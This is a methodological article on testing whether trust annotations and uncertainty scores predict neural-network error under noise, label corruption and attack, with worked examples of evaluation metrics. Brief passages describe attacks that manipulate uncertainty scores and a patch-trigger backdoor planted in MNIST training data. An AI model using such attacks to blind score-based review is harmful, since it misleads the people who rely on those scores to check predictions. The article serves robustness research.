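# Do data-quality and uncertainty scores predict model error under noise and attack?

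## The scores, the errors and how a test is set up

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. A neural network learns to do this from training examples. Each example consists of input values (features) and a label, the class that somebody recorded for it. Labels can be wrong, features can be noisy, and an attacker may alter the inputs to a network in use. Researchers have proposed many scores to help identify these problems. A *trust annotation* is a score that rates the reliability of a feature, a label, an example or a whole dataset. An *uncertainty score* is a score for a single prediction, and it should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

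People use these scores to make decisions. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor who uses them to decide which automatic tumour outlines need a closer look. This only helps if outlines with high scores are wrong more often, which has to be measured for each type of score.

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, ran an experiment that includes both kinds of score. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, mislabelled a share of the training images, and trained a small network on the result. The output score is the network's *confidence*, the probability it gives its chosen class, averaged over clean images. For the data score, they annotated the training labels with opinions in subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and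 uncertainty that sum to one. From these annotations, and from how strongly training kept correcting each weight, they computed a single trust value for the network, which is the belief part of the resulting opinion. The *error rate* below is the share of test predictions that differ from the correct label.

| Training labels flipped | Error rate | Mean confidence | Trust, labels marked "unknown" | Trust, labels marked with the flip rate |
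| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.1% | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.951 |
| 30% | 6.3% | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.872 |
| 50% | 17.2% | 0.476 | 0.681 | 0.805 |

Confidence falls every time the error rate rises, but in the last row it is 0.476 for a network that is right on 82.8% of the images. The trust value for "unknown" labels drops at the first level of corruption, then stays the same while the error rate more than triples. The trust value in the last column falls steadily, but there the experimenters had put the flip rate into the annotation. Whether any of these results counts as a success depends on what "predicts error" means.

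### Three degradations

*Feature noise* is random change to input values during training, testing or both. Image studies usually use a dataset such as CIFAR-10-C, which contains images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) degraded in 15 ways, each at five levels of strength, or *severity*. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses one of the 15, Gaussian noise, at severities 1, 3 and 5. For a table of medical measurements, Ouattara and colleagues used cruder methods, adding uniform noise to the features in one condition and replacing the values with random ones in a harsher condition.

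*Label corruption* replaces training labels with wrong ones, at random or systematically. In the simplest version, which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls uniform noise, each label has the same probability p of being replaced by one of the other k − 1 classes, all equally likely. Procedures differ in ways that are easy to overlook. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels uniformly at random. If the replacement can be the original class, a tenth of the replaced labels in a ten-class problem are still correct, so a nominal corruption rate of 50% is really 45%.

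An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, bounded change to an input, chosen to damage the model's output or its score. For an input x, the size of the change δ must stay below a budget ε. Attackers usually look for a δ that makes the prediction wrong. Ledda and colleagues consider an attacker who does not care about the prediction and looks for the δ that makes the uncertainty score of x + δ as small or as large as possible. This attacker can ruin the relation between score and error without changing the error rate. Random noise of the same size has no particular tendency to do this.

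A *backdoor* combines these. The attacker adds a pattern to the training data so that the network later misclassifies inputs containing it. Ouattara and colleagues poisoned a third of the MNIST training images by adding a patch in the corner and flipping the labels of sixes and nines. The trained network then classified 97.6% of clean sixes correctly, but only 1% of patched ones.

### The common prediction scores

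The last layer of a classifier produces a raw number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Most uncertainty scores start from these values. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) covers all of the following.

- The *largest softmax output* is the confidence itself; one minus it serves as the uncertainty score. It costs nothing extra.
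- *Entropy*, −Σ p log p over the classes, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally.
- A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks, commonly five, that start training from different random weights. One averages their probabilities, and their disagreement gives a further score.
- *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout is a training device that switches off random units; here it stays on at test time, and one runs the same input many times and looks at the average or the variance of the outputs.
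- An *evidential network* outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters, so it shrinks as the network accumulates evidence for any class.
- *Distance scores* measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that these aim at inputs from outside the training distribution more than at misclassified ones.

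### Noise in the data, ignorance in the model

Authors often sort these scores by the source of the uncertainty, and *JUCAL* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process that generates the data, such as label noise or overlapping classes, and it would remain even for someone who knew the true distribution. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about that distribution, and it should shrink with more training data.

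A standard way to split an ensemble's uncertainty uses entropy. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. If two networks each give a picture 50% "cat" and 50% "dog", the average is also 50/50 and has the same entropy as each member, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one network instead gives 100% "cat" and the other 100% "dog", the average is still 50/50, but each member's entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

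The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not seem to be fixed. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can move from one side to the other when the model class or the set of features changes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the ensemble-style formula counts all the uncertainty as epistemic, although no amount of further data from the deployment distribution would reduce it (a single observation of a different sort would). In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) show a problem that matters more for predicting error. The spread among plausible models can be small where the prediction is badly wrong, because models that are too simple in the same way make the same mistake. They built datasets in which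 they could compute a predictor's expected loss directly, tried 17 methods, and found that most of the estimates followed the spread more closely than the loss.

Experiments also give little support for the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites results in which "aleatoric" scores were about as good as "epistemic" ones at spotting inputs from outside the training distribution, and "epistemic" scores were as good at predicting disagreement among human annotators. The names suggest that epistemic scores should be better at the first task and aleatoric scores at the second. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) likewise could not tell the two types apart by their performance once the test data shifted. The name "aleatoric" is therefore a poor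 reason to expect a score to react to wrong labels, so one has to test whether it does.

### Three claims that sound alike

Ledda and colleagues point out that uncertainty has no ground truth: nobody can look up how uncertain a model should have been about an image. Since we can check whether a prediction was wrong, we can call a score "correct" to the extent that errors are more frequent at higher values. This can still mean three things.

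The claim about *ranking* is that, within one set of predictions, the wrong ones get higher uncertainty than the right ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes the ideal, in which every correct prediction ranks above every incorrect one in confidence, so a user who rejects predictions from least to most confident removes every error before rejecting a correct prediction. The claim about *tracking* is that the average score moves with the error rate when conditions change, for example from 10% to 30% wrong labels. The claim about *value* is that the number can be taken literally, so that about 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. This last property is usually called calibration.

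None of these implies the others, and toy scores show why.

- Replace each confidence with its percentile among the predictions in the same test set. The ranking is intact, but the average is one half whatever the error rate, so tracking is gone.
- Give every prediction the severity of the noise in its test set. This may track the error rate very well, and it cannot rank two predictions from the same set.
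- Give every prediction the overall accuracy of the model. As a value this is exactly right on average, and it ranks nothing.

Real scores can also meet one of these claims and fail another. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applied temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one fitted constant, to networks trained on CIFAR-100 (the hundred-class sibling of CIFAR-10). Calibration improved significantly, but the gap between the actual and ideal ordering of predictions did not close. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), where networks predict air pressure over car bodies, sampling methods gave intervals of the wrong size but still assigned larger uncertainties where the errors were larger. In the MNIST table, confidence tracks error over four conditions but fails the value claim. The trust figures in that table each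 describe a whole network, so the ranking claim does not apply to them. It would also be unfair to test them against the value claim, because Ouattara and colleagues say that trust is not a probability of correctness.

A fourth claim, that the score picks out degraded data, is often used in place of these three. This is *corruption detection*, which concerns whether the input is degraded rather than whether the model gets it wrong. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that distinguishes apes from bears. If the network is shown an ape of a breed missing from the training set, people can disagree about whether the image is an "outlier", but not about whether the network called it a bear. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters from quirks in their signals, makes the same point. The network may well classify a sample from an unseen recording setting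 correctly, and may get a familiar one wrong if it lies near a decision boundary. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) therefore tests each score twice, once on the pixels that the model got wrong and once on the regions that the experimenters had filled with noise.

The difference can reverse which score performs better. Ouattara and colleagues corrupted MNIST images at test time and compared their per-image trust score with plain confidence. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with 0.5 for chance. The AUROC for separating corrupted images from clean ones was 0.972 for trust and 0.631 for confidence. The AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, called the *failure AUROC*, was 0.895 for trust and 0.974 for confidence under corruption. They attribute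 this to accuracy barely dropping. The network still read most of the corrupted digits correctly, so a score that is low for every corrupted digit is also low for many correct predictions.

### The test in steps

1. **State the claim.** Ranking, tracking or value, and on which data, before seeing results. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, compared nine uncertainty methods on a task of telling simple sentences from complex ones, using nine metrics, and the first thing they noticed was that the metrics disagreed about the methods. With that much choice, somebody who picks the claim afterwards can usually find one that the favoured score satisfies.

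2. **Fix the score, and if possible the classifier.** Settings that look like details can move a score a long way. In a breast-cancer experiment by Ouattara and colleagues, a network trained on clean, fully trusted data got a trust value of 0.62 or 0.88 depending on one threshold for what counts as a large correction during training. Jaeger and colleagues found that even number formats matter: with the default 32-bit precision, very high confidences round to exactly 1 and their order is lost. For one large pretrained network on CIFAR-10 this lowered the failure AUROC of plain confidence from 0.95 to 0.86. The classifier needs fixing because a method that changes it, for example by adding dropout, also changes which predictions are wrong. A method that makes the network worse may add mistakes that are easy to spot, and its failure AUROC then goes up. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*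 (2022) therefore kept the same model for the different scores wherever it could. Where one can't, accuracy has to appear next to the score.

3. **Choose where the degradation enters, and how strong it is.** Corrupted training data with a clean test set shows what a damaged model does with good inputs. Clean training data with a corrupted test set shows what a sound model does with bad ones. Doing both at once mixes the two effects, so it is worth having the separate conditions as well. The severities should include zero and several steps above it. If Ouattara and colleagues had tried only 0% and 50% flipped labels, the fourth column of the table would show a large fall in trust beside a large rise in error, and it would look like an excellent tracker.

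4. **Retrain with several seeds.** A random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and (usually) which labels get flipped. Jaeger and colleagues averaged most results over five runs and went to ten on one medical dataset because its results were so volatile. For the backdoored network Ouattara and colleagues trained ten times and found a trust of 0.884 ± 0.001 for the clean digit 3 and 0.503 ± 0.035 for the poisoned digit 6, a difference that no reasonable amount of luck explains. Their breast-cancer comparison of trusted labels with trusted features, 0.32 against 0.29, comes from single runs. They found the same order at both threshold settings and state it only qualitatively, which seems about right for a gap that small. For the tracking claim it also helps to remember what the data points are. Each trained network is one, so 10,000 test images and four severities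 still make four points per seed.

5. **Measure error against clean labels.** If the labels used for checking are corrupted too, the measured accuracy is something else. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* spells out what then counts as correct: the prediction matches an intact label, or a wrong prediction happens to match a corrupted one. Under uniform noise, and if mistakes and corrupted labels coincide only by chance, a true accuracy A shows up as A(1 − p) + (1 − A)p/(k − 1). With ten classes, 30% noise and a model that is right 95% of the time, this comes to about 67%. The apparent error rate is 33% when the real one is 5%, and it would rise with p even if the model never changed. The opposite illusion exists as well. When Ouattara and colleagues replaced every label in the two-class breast-cancer training set with the wrong one, the network scored 96–98% on its own training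 labels and 3–4% on the clean test set. Even "clean" here means as clean as the benchmark's makers left it.

6. **Compare with controls.** At least a constant score, shuffled scores, plain softmax confidence, and severity alone.

The controls need some explanation, because each takes away a different cheap route to a good result.

A *constant score* serves as a no-information baseline. Its failure AUROC is 0.5 by definition, but it can look respectable on metrics that also reward accuracy, because the model is mostly right. For methods that use trust annotations, a similar test holds the annotation constant and leaves the rest of the method running. When Ouattara and colleagues replaced their estimated opinions about the input with "fully trusted" throughout, the AUROC for detecting corrupted images fell from 0.972 to 0.639, about the level of plain confidence. As they note, almost all of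 the detection had come from the input annotation.

*Shuffled scores* are the original scores reassigned to the predictions at random. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large an association can arise by chance, which matters most when there are few errors. A network with 98% accuracy makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 test images, so the result can shift noticeably if a few of those mistakes happen to get high or low scores. Scores should be shuffled only within each condition, because shuffling across conditions also removes the differences between them, which the fourth control covers.

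Plain softmax confidence is the control that new methods most often fail to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from four research communities over several kinds of shift, and none was better across the range. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* reached the same conclusion for medical images in the same year. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* still describes it as a strong baseline in October 2026. There are exceptions. Khallaf and Sharoff found confidence competitive on familiar, well-resourced languages but weaker when the domain shifted, where dropout-based scores held up better. Because the classifier already produces softmax confidence, a score that doesn't improve on it isn't worth adding, at least for ranking errors.

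Studies of degraded data need an extra control, *severity alone*, which tests how well the severity of the degradation predicts error by itself. Suppose a clean test set has 5% errors, a noisy one of equal size has 45%, and the "score" is 0 for every clean image and 1 for every noisy one. When the two sets are pooled, nine tenths of the wrong predictions come from the noisy set and 63% of the right ones from the clean set, so the failure AUROC is 0.77, with ties counting half. That would pass for a decent uncertainty score, yet it contains no information about which noisy images the network will misread. Any other score that reaches 0.77 on the pooled data may also only be separating clean images from noisy ones. The remedy is to compute the ranking within each severity as well, and to check whether a score that tracks error adds any information beyond the severity.

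### When the score has been given the answer

A trust score can track model error partly because of how the test is set up. Suppose an experimenter flips 30% of the training labels, marks exactly those labels as distrusted, trains the network and computes a trust score from the annotations. Across repeated tests with 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels flipped, trust falls as error rises. But the annotations already record which labels were flipped, so some of this agreement was there before training began.

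The breast-cancer experiment contains a direct measurement of this effect. Ouattara and colleagues took one condition, with noisy features and noisy labels, and annotated it in two ways. With everything marked as uncertain, the trust value was 0.28. With the same data marked as a quarter trusted, a quarter distrusted and half uncertain, it was 0.11. The network's accuracy was 85% on the test set in both cases. Trust fell by more than half and nothing about the errors had changed. (They attribute part of the drop to the operators they chose, which let distrust accumulate by design.)

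How much this matters depends on where the annotations come from. There are four possibilities, and *PaTAS* has examples of all of them.

An *oracle assignment* is made by an experimenter who knows which data were degraded. It tests the scoring method separately from the quality of the annotations, since a method that cannot turn perfect annotations into a sensible score is unlikely to do better with poor ones. It does not test whether anyone could obtain such annotations in practice, and a correlation with error under oracle assignment is best read as an upper limit.

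A *rate-informed* annotation encodes how much is wrong but not where. In the last column of the MNIST table, every label has the same opinion, with belief 1 − p and uncertainty p. As belief falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5, the trust value falls from 0.951 to 0.872 to 0.805. The calculation therefore preserves the order of severity, which is useful to someone who has a good estimate of p from another source. Because p was an input, the result can't show that the method detected the severity, and the obvious control is to use p itself as the score.

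An *estimated* annotation comes from the data, without access to the list of what was degraded. Ouattara and colleagues scored each pixel by how well it conformed to the statistics of the training images. On the backdoored network, these estimates separated patched from clean images perfectly, and the clean digit still had a higher trust score than the poisoned one (0.780 against 0.499, compared with 0.871 against 0.559 for the oracle annotations). Only estimated annotations can support a claim about the whole chain from raw data to score, but the data used for estimating may be degraded too. When Ouattara and colleagues fitted the pixel statistics on the poisoned training set, the AUROC for spotting the patch fell from 1.000 to 0.73 for one digit and 0.67 for the other. Even the perfect separation shows only that the estimates can detect the patch. On clean images the network classified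 98.0% of threes and 97.6% of sixes correctly, so the large trust gap between the two digits corresponds to almost no gap in error.

An *uninformed* annotation marks every label "unknown", with zero belief and zero disbelief. If it is also the same in every condition, any change in the score must come from the training itself, which makes it the cleanest evidence against circularity. The fourth column of the MNIST table, where trust falls from 0.998 to 0.682 once a tenth of the labels are wrong, may be such evidence. But at 0% flipped labels the two trust columns agree exactly, and a rate-informed label with p = 0 is fully trusted. Perhaps "unknown" and "fully trusted" labels happen to give the same result on clean data. Or perhaps the clean network had trusted labels in both columns, in which case some of the drop comes from switching the annotation to "unknown" and would have appeared without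 any corruption. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Trust then stays roughly flat at higher corruption rates, which Ouattara and colleagues attribute to practically every batch of 128 training examples already containing wrong labels at 10% corruption. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle which explanation of the initial drop is right.

A crossed design would show whether trust falls because of the annotation or because the method detects wrong labels. Models would be trained on clean and on corrupted labels, with each version annotated both as trusted and as unknown (or, for an oracle method, both with the true list and with a random list of the same length). This gives four combinations instead of the usual two. If trust falls as far on clean data as on corrupted data under the same pessimistic annotation, the annotation caused the drop. If it falls further on corrupted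 data, the extra drop measures what the method detected without the annotation, and this is the part to compare with the error rate.

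## Metrics that compare a score with accuracy

A metric reduces a list of scores and a list of outcomes to one number. Some metrics test a single claim (ranking, tracking or value), and others also depend on the classifier's accuracy. For example, suppose a two-class classifier makes ten predictions, and the fourth, eighth and tenth most confident are wrong, so its accuracy is 0.7.

| Rank | Confidence | Outcome | Errors so far ÷ predictions so far | Errors so far ÷ all ten |
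| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.78 | right | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.72 | wrong | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.64 | right | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.56 | wrong | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.7 right | 0.153 | 0.11 |

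### Ranking within one test set

*Failure AUROC* compares every wrong prediction with every right one. With W wrong and R right predictions,

failure AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong prediction is the more uncertain + half the tied pairs) / (W × R).

Pairing each of the 3 errors with each of the 7 correct predictions gives 21 pairs. The error at rank 4 has lower confidence than three of the correct predictions, the error at rank 8 has lower confidence than six, and the error at rank 10 has lower confidence than all seven. The result is (3 + 6 + 7)/21 = 16/21 = 0.76. This metric depends only on the order of the scores, so it tests only the ranking claim and also works for scores that aren't probabilities.

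The other two ranking metrics imagine a user who accepts the most confident predictions and rejects the rest. *Coverage* is the share of predictions accepted, and *selective risk* is the error rate among the accepted ones. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and AURC is the area under it. If E(t) is the number of errors among the t most confident of N predictions,

AURC = (1/N) × Σ E(t)/t, summed over t = 1 to N.

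This is the average of the fourth column, 0.153, and lower is better. It would be 0.065 if all three errors were at the bottom of the list, and 0.3 on average if the order were random.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed AUGRC as a replacement. They divide the accepted errors by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones, and call the result the generalized risk. The area is then

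AUGRC = (1/N) × Σ E(t)/N,

the average of the last column, 0.11. Averaged over all thresholds, accepted errors make up 11% of the cases that the system processes. AUGRC lies between 0 and ½, and lower is better.

AURC and AUGRC both depend on the accuracy of the classifier as well as on the ranking. For AUGRC, Traub and colleagues derive the exact relation:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

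The second term remains even when the ranking is perfect, because a user who accepts every prediction also accepts every error. The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. Their sum, AUGRC, equals half the probability that the more confident of two randomly drawn predictions is wrong.

For the ten predictions, the formula gives 5/21 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.095, slightly below the 0.11 from the table. The formula treats the threshold as moving smoothly, so on average it counts half of each error when the error enters the accepted set, while the table counts the whole error. The difference is (1 − acc)/(2N), which is 0.015 here and 0.0000025 for 10,000 images with 5% errors.

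### Why AUGRC rather than AURC

AURC and AUGRC differ in how much an error adds at each rank. An error at rank r adds (1/N) × (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N) to AURC and (N − r + 1)/N² to AUGRC. (The appendix by Traub and colleagues has −1 where the second expression needs +1; with −1, an error at the last rank would lower the total.) If the error at rank 4 moves to rank 1, AURC rises from 0.153 to 0.337 and AUGRC from 0.11 to 0.14.

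This weighting can reverse a comparison. If a second score puts the three errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8, its failure AUROC is 15/21 = 0.71, worse than the first score's 0.76, and its AUGRC is 0.12, also worse. But its AURC is 0.146, better than the first score's 0.153. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the poorer ranking gets the better AURC because the first score has one fairly confident mistake.

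Traub and colleagues found a real example on CIFAR-10 when they compared DeepGamblers, a network trained with an option to abstain, with the entropy of predictions under Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC. Just four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. The images behind these confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test labels.

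On five of six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores. Traub and colleagues resampled each test set 500 times and found the rankings stable under either metric, so the difference doesn't look like sampling noise. The choice of metric therefore matters in practice, though these results can't establish which metric is right.

They base this on five requirements: a metric should respond to both accuracy and ranking, improve whenever one of them improves and the other stays the same, have a ranking part that people can interpret, work with any confidence score, and work with error measures other than plain accuracy. Of the metrics they examined, only AUGRC met all five. They proposed AUGRC and also wrote the requirements, but the second requirement is hard to dispute, and AURC fails it in the ten-prediction example.

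Traub and colleagues still see a use for selective risk at a fixed threshold, because a patient whose case the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted cases are wrong, but they object to averaging it over all thresholds. AUGRC over the full range isn't ideal either for someone who will only accept the most confident tenth of predictions, and they suggest computing it over the relevant part of the range.

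### Models with different accuracy

In the ten-prediction example, failure AUROC can rise considerably when the model gets worse. If the classifier also gets the prediction at rank 9 wrong, failure AUROC rises from 0.76 to 21/24 = 0.875, because the new error is easy to spot. Fixing the error at rank 10 instead lowers failure AUROC from 0.76 to 9/16 = 0.56, because the two remaining errors are harder to spot. AUGRC worsens to 0.13 with the extra error and improves to 0.10 with the fix.

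AUGRC misleads in a different way when it is used to judge whether a score predicts error. By the formula, a model with 10% errors and a random score has an AUGRC of 0.050, while a model with 20% errors and a failure AUROC of 0.8 has 0.052. The first model is the better system overall, but its score contains no information about which predictions are wrong.

The same thing happens when corruption lowers accuracy. Traub and colleagues report that the AUGRC of plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.0049 on clean images to 0.068 on corrupted ones, averaged over five severities. This increase doesn't by itself show that confidence ranks errors less well under corruption, because AUGRC also rises with the error rate. If failure AUROC stays at 0.9 while the error rate goes from 5% to 30%, AUGRC rises by about as much, from 0.006 to 0.066.

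Subtracting the best possible value from AURC or AUGRC does not remove the effect of accuracy. Researchers introduced e-AURC, the version of AURC with this subtraction, for that purpose, but later work found that it still depends on accuracy. For AUGRC, the subtraction leaves (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc), where the first factor measures only ranking but the others still depend on accuracy. Dividing by acc × (1 − acc) leaves 1 − AUROC, which is equivalent to using failure AUROC.

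Keeping the classifier fixed avoids the problem, and this is often possible. Gillis and Trappenberg note that any method that yields several sampled predictions can be paired with any measure that summarizes them. For example, researchers can compare the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction with the disagreement among its members without changing any predicted class. If the classifiers must differ, the comparison needs to include accuracy, failure AUROC and AUGRC.

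### The pooling trap

The severity-alone control can reach a respectable failure AUROC on pooled data, though the value depends on the classifier and the mixture of images. For example, a classifier might have an error rate of 2% on a clean set and 40% on a corrupted set of the same size. All scores within each set are tied, so the failure AUROC within each set is 0.5.

For a score with two values, the pooled failure AUROC is ½ + (w − r)/2, where w is the share of wrong predictions that come from the corrupted set and r is the share of right predictions that come from it. Here w = 0.40/0.42 = 0.952 and r = 0.60/1.58 = 0.380, so the AUROC is 0.79.

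If the classifier is instead robust, and its error rate stays at 2% under corruption, the same score still separates corrupted images from clean ones perfectly. But w and r are then both ½, and the pooled failure AUROC is 0.5. The 0.79 came from the difference in error rate between the two sets, which depends on the classifier and the corruption.

The pooled figure also depends on the proportions of clean and corrupted images. With the original error rates, the same score gets 0.81 when there are nine clean images for every corrupted one, and 0.57 when there are nine corrupted images for every clean one. The experimenter picks these proportions, so a pooled figure from one benchmark is weak evidence of how the score will perform where corruption is rarer or more common.

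Pooling can also hide a good ranking. Suppose a score is each prediction's uncertainty percentile within its own set, clean or corrupted, and it ranks every wrong prediction above every right one in that set. The failure AUROC is 1.0 on each set but about 0.89 when they are pooled, because many right predictions on clean images have higher uncertainty percentiles than wrong predictions on corrupted images. If a system will receive a mix of images without knowing which are corrupted, this drop is a real loss in performance and the pooled figure is relevant.

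### Checking the value of a confidence

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) tests the value claim. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin. With ten bins of width 0.1, the top bin of the example holds four predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75. The gap of 0.20 has a weight of 0.4. Adding the other bins gives an ECE of 0.25.

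With two bins of width 0.5, all ten predictions fall in the upper bin. The ECE is then |0.70 − 0.82| = 0.12, half as large for the same predictions. Using only ten predictions exaggerates this effect, but ECE depends on the bins at any sample size, so two ECE values are comparable only if they use the same bins.

ECE does not measure ranking. If seven of ten predictions are correct, assigning a confidence of 0.7 to all ten gives an ECE of zero. ECE also applies only to scores meant as probabilities, which excludes most distance scores.

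The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between a probability and what happened. For two classes it is

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (f − y)²,

where f is the probability of class 1 and y is 1 or 0. It comes to the same thing if f is the confidence in the chosen class and y records whether the choice was right. The ten predictions score 0.191, and the error made with confidence 0.92 accounts for 0.085 of that. (The usual version for many classes sums the squares over all classes, which would double the figure here.) Lower is better, and the constant confidence of 0.7 scores 0.21.

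The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. It depends on the confidence values, their ranking and the classifier's accuracy, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a change. In the example, pulling every confidence towards 0.5 until the average is 0.70 lowers the Brier score to 0.185 without changing the ranking. Traub and colleagues reject it for selective classification for this reason, and because it doesn't work with scores that don't come directly from the classifier's output. The same applies to the *negative log-likelihood*, another proper scoring rule, which averages −log of the probability given to the true class.

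### Tracking across conditions

For the tracking claim, a rank correlation measures whether the mean score and the error rate rise together. *Kendall's τ* looks at every pair of conditions:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs have the same order by score and by accuracy. Spearman's correlation serves the same purpose by computing an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

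The MNIST table from Ouattara and colleagues has four conditions, which make six pairs. If lower confidence and lower trust count as higher uncertainty, τ is 1 for confidence. For the trust value of labels marked "unknown", τ is still 0.83, because five pairs agree and one is tied, even though the value is almost flat after its first drop. The last drop of 0.001 counts as much as the first drop of 0.316, so a plot or table of the actual values should accompany any rank correlation.

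A τ of 1 across four conditions also doesn't prove much, because four values in random order match a given order with probability 1/24, and three do so with probability 1/6. Severity alone gives τ = 1 whenever error rises with it. Conditions in which error doesn't consistently rise with severity, such as several kinds of noise with different effects at the same nominal level, could separate an informative score from this control.

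### Judging a score by the decisions it serves

All of these metrics are proxies for whether people make better decisions with the score than without it. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that evaluation should measure this directly and that the usual metrics often fail to do so.

Suppose that, for the ten predictions, an accepted error costs 1 and a human review, which always gets the answer right, costs 0.2. A user who takes the confidences literally reviews everything below 0.8. This leads to four reviews and one accepted error, for a total cost of 1.8, compared with 2.0 for reviewing everything and 3.0 for reviewing nothing, so the score helps a little. If a review costs 0.1, the same user reviews everything below 0.9, and following the score becomes harmful because the total cost is 1.6, compared with 1.0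 for reviewing all ten. The score's failure AUROC is 0.76 in both cases. Accepting only the top three predictions would have cost 0.7 in the second case, so the score ranked the predictions well enough for this decision, but its values were too inaccurate to set the review threshold.

Schneider and colleagues formalize this idea for a family of decisions that differ in one parameter, such as how much worse one mistake is than another. They call a metric *decision-aligned* with the family if it ranks all possible predictions in the same order as the average utility under some weighting of the parameter's values. They call that weighting the metric's implicit prior.

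The simplest family of decisions is whether to treat a patient. Unnecessary treatment has a loss of c, a missed disease has a loss of 1 − c, and the best policy is to treat when the predicted probability of disease, f, exceeds c. Decision makers whose c is below f therefore wrongly treat a healthy patient. Giving every c a weight of 2 and adding up their losses yields ∫ 2c dc from 0 to f, which is f², the Brier score for that patient. The Brier score thus weights all values of c equally. The negative log-likelihood has the weighting 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as the loss from either mistake approaches zero. Accuracy puts all its weight on c = ½, where both mistakes have the same loss.

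Schneider and colleagues call all three priors "pathological". That seems fair for the log-likelihood and for accuracy in medicine, where a missed disease usually does much more harm than a false alarm. The word is harsh for a uniform weighting, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how harmful each kind of error is.

ECE, AURC and failure AUROC have no such weighting for this family. The total loss from treatment decisions is a sum over patients, so the effect of changing one patient's forecast can't depend on the other patients' forecasts, but for AURC it does. For example, if a diseased patient has a forecast of 0.9 and a healthy patient has a wrong forecast of 0.8, lowering the first forecast to 0.51 raises AURC from 0.25 to 0.75. If the healthy patient has a correct forecast of 0.01 instead, the same change leaves AURC at 0. AUGRC, which Schneider and colleagues don't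 examine, fails in the same way. It rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in the first case and stays at 0 in the second.

Ranking metrics can still be useful for decisions. Suppose a hospital can review a fixed number of cases and accepts the t most confident predictions. The harm is the number of errors among those t. Averaging this harm with equal weight for every t gives AUGRC, up to a constant, so AUGRC is decision-aligned with reviewing a fixed number of cases. AURC is aligned with the same family under weights proportional to 1/t, which give the most weight to hospitals that accept very few predictions. Traub and colleagues make the same objection to AURC in different terms. Whether a metric is aligned depends on the decision, and Schneider and colleagues' definition allows for that, although their tables cover only a few families.

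As a replacement, they propose *prior-weighted utility*, the average loss over a family of decisions under a stated, plausible weighting of the family's parameter. For the treatment decision, they use a weighting that peaks at c = 0.1, where a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm.

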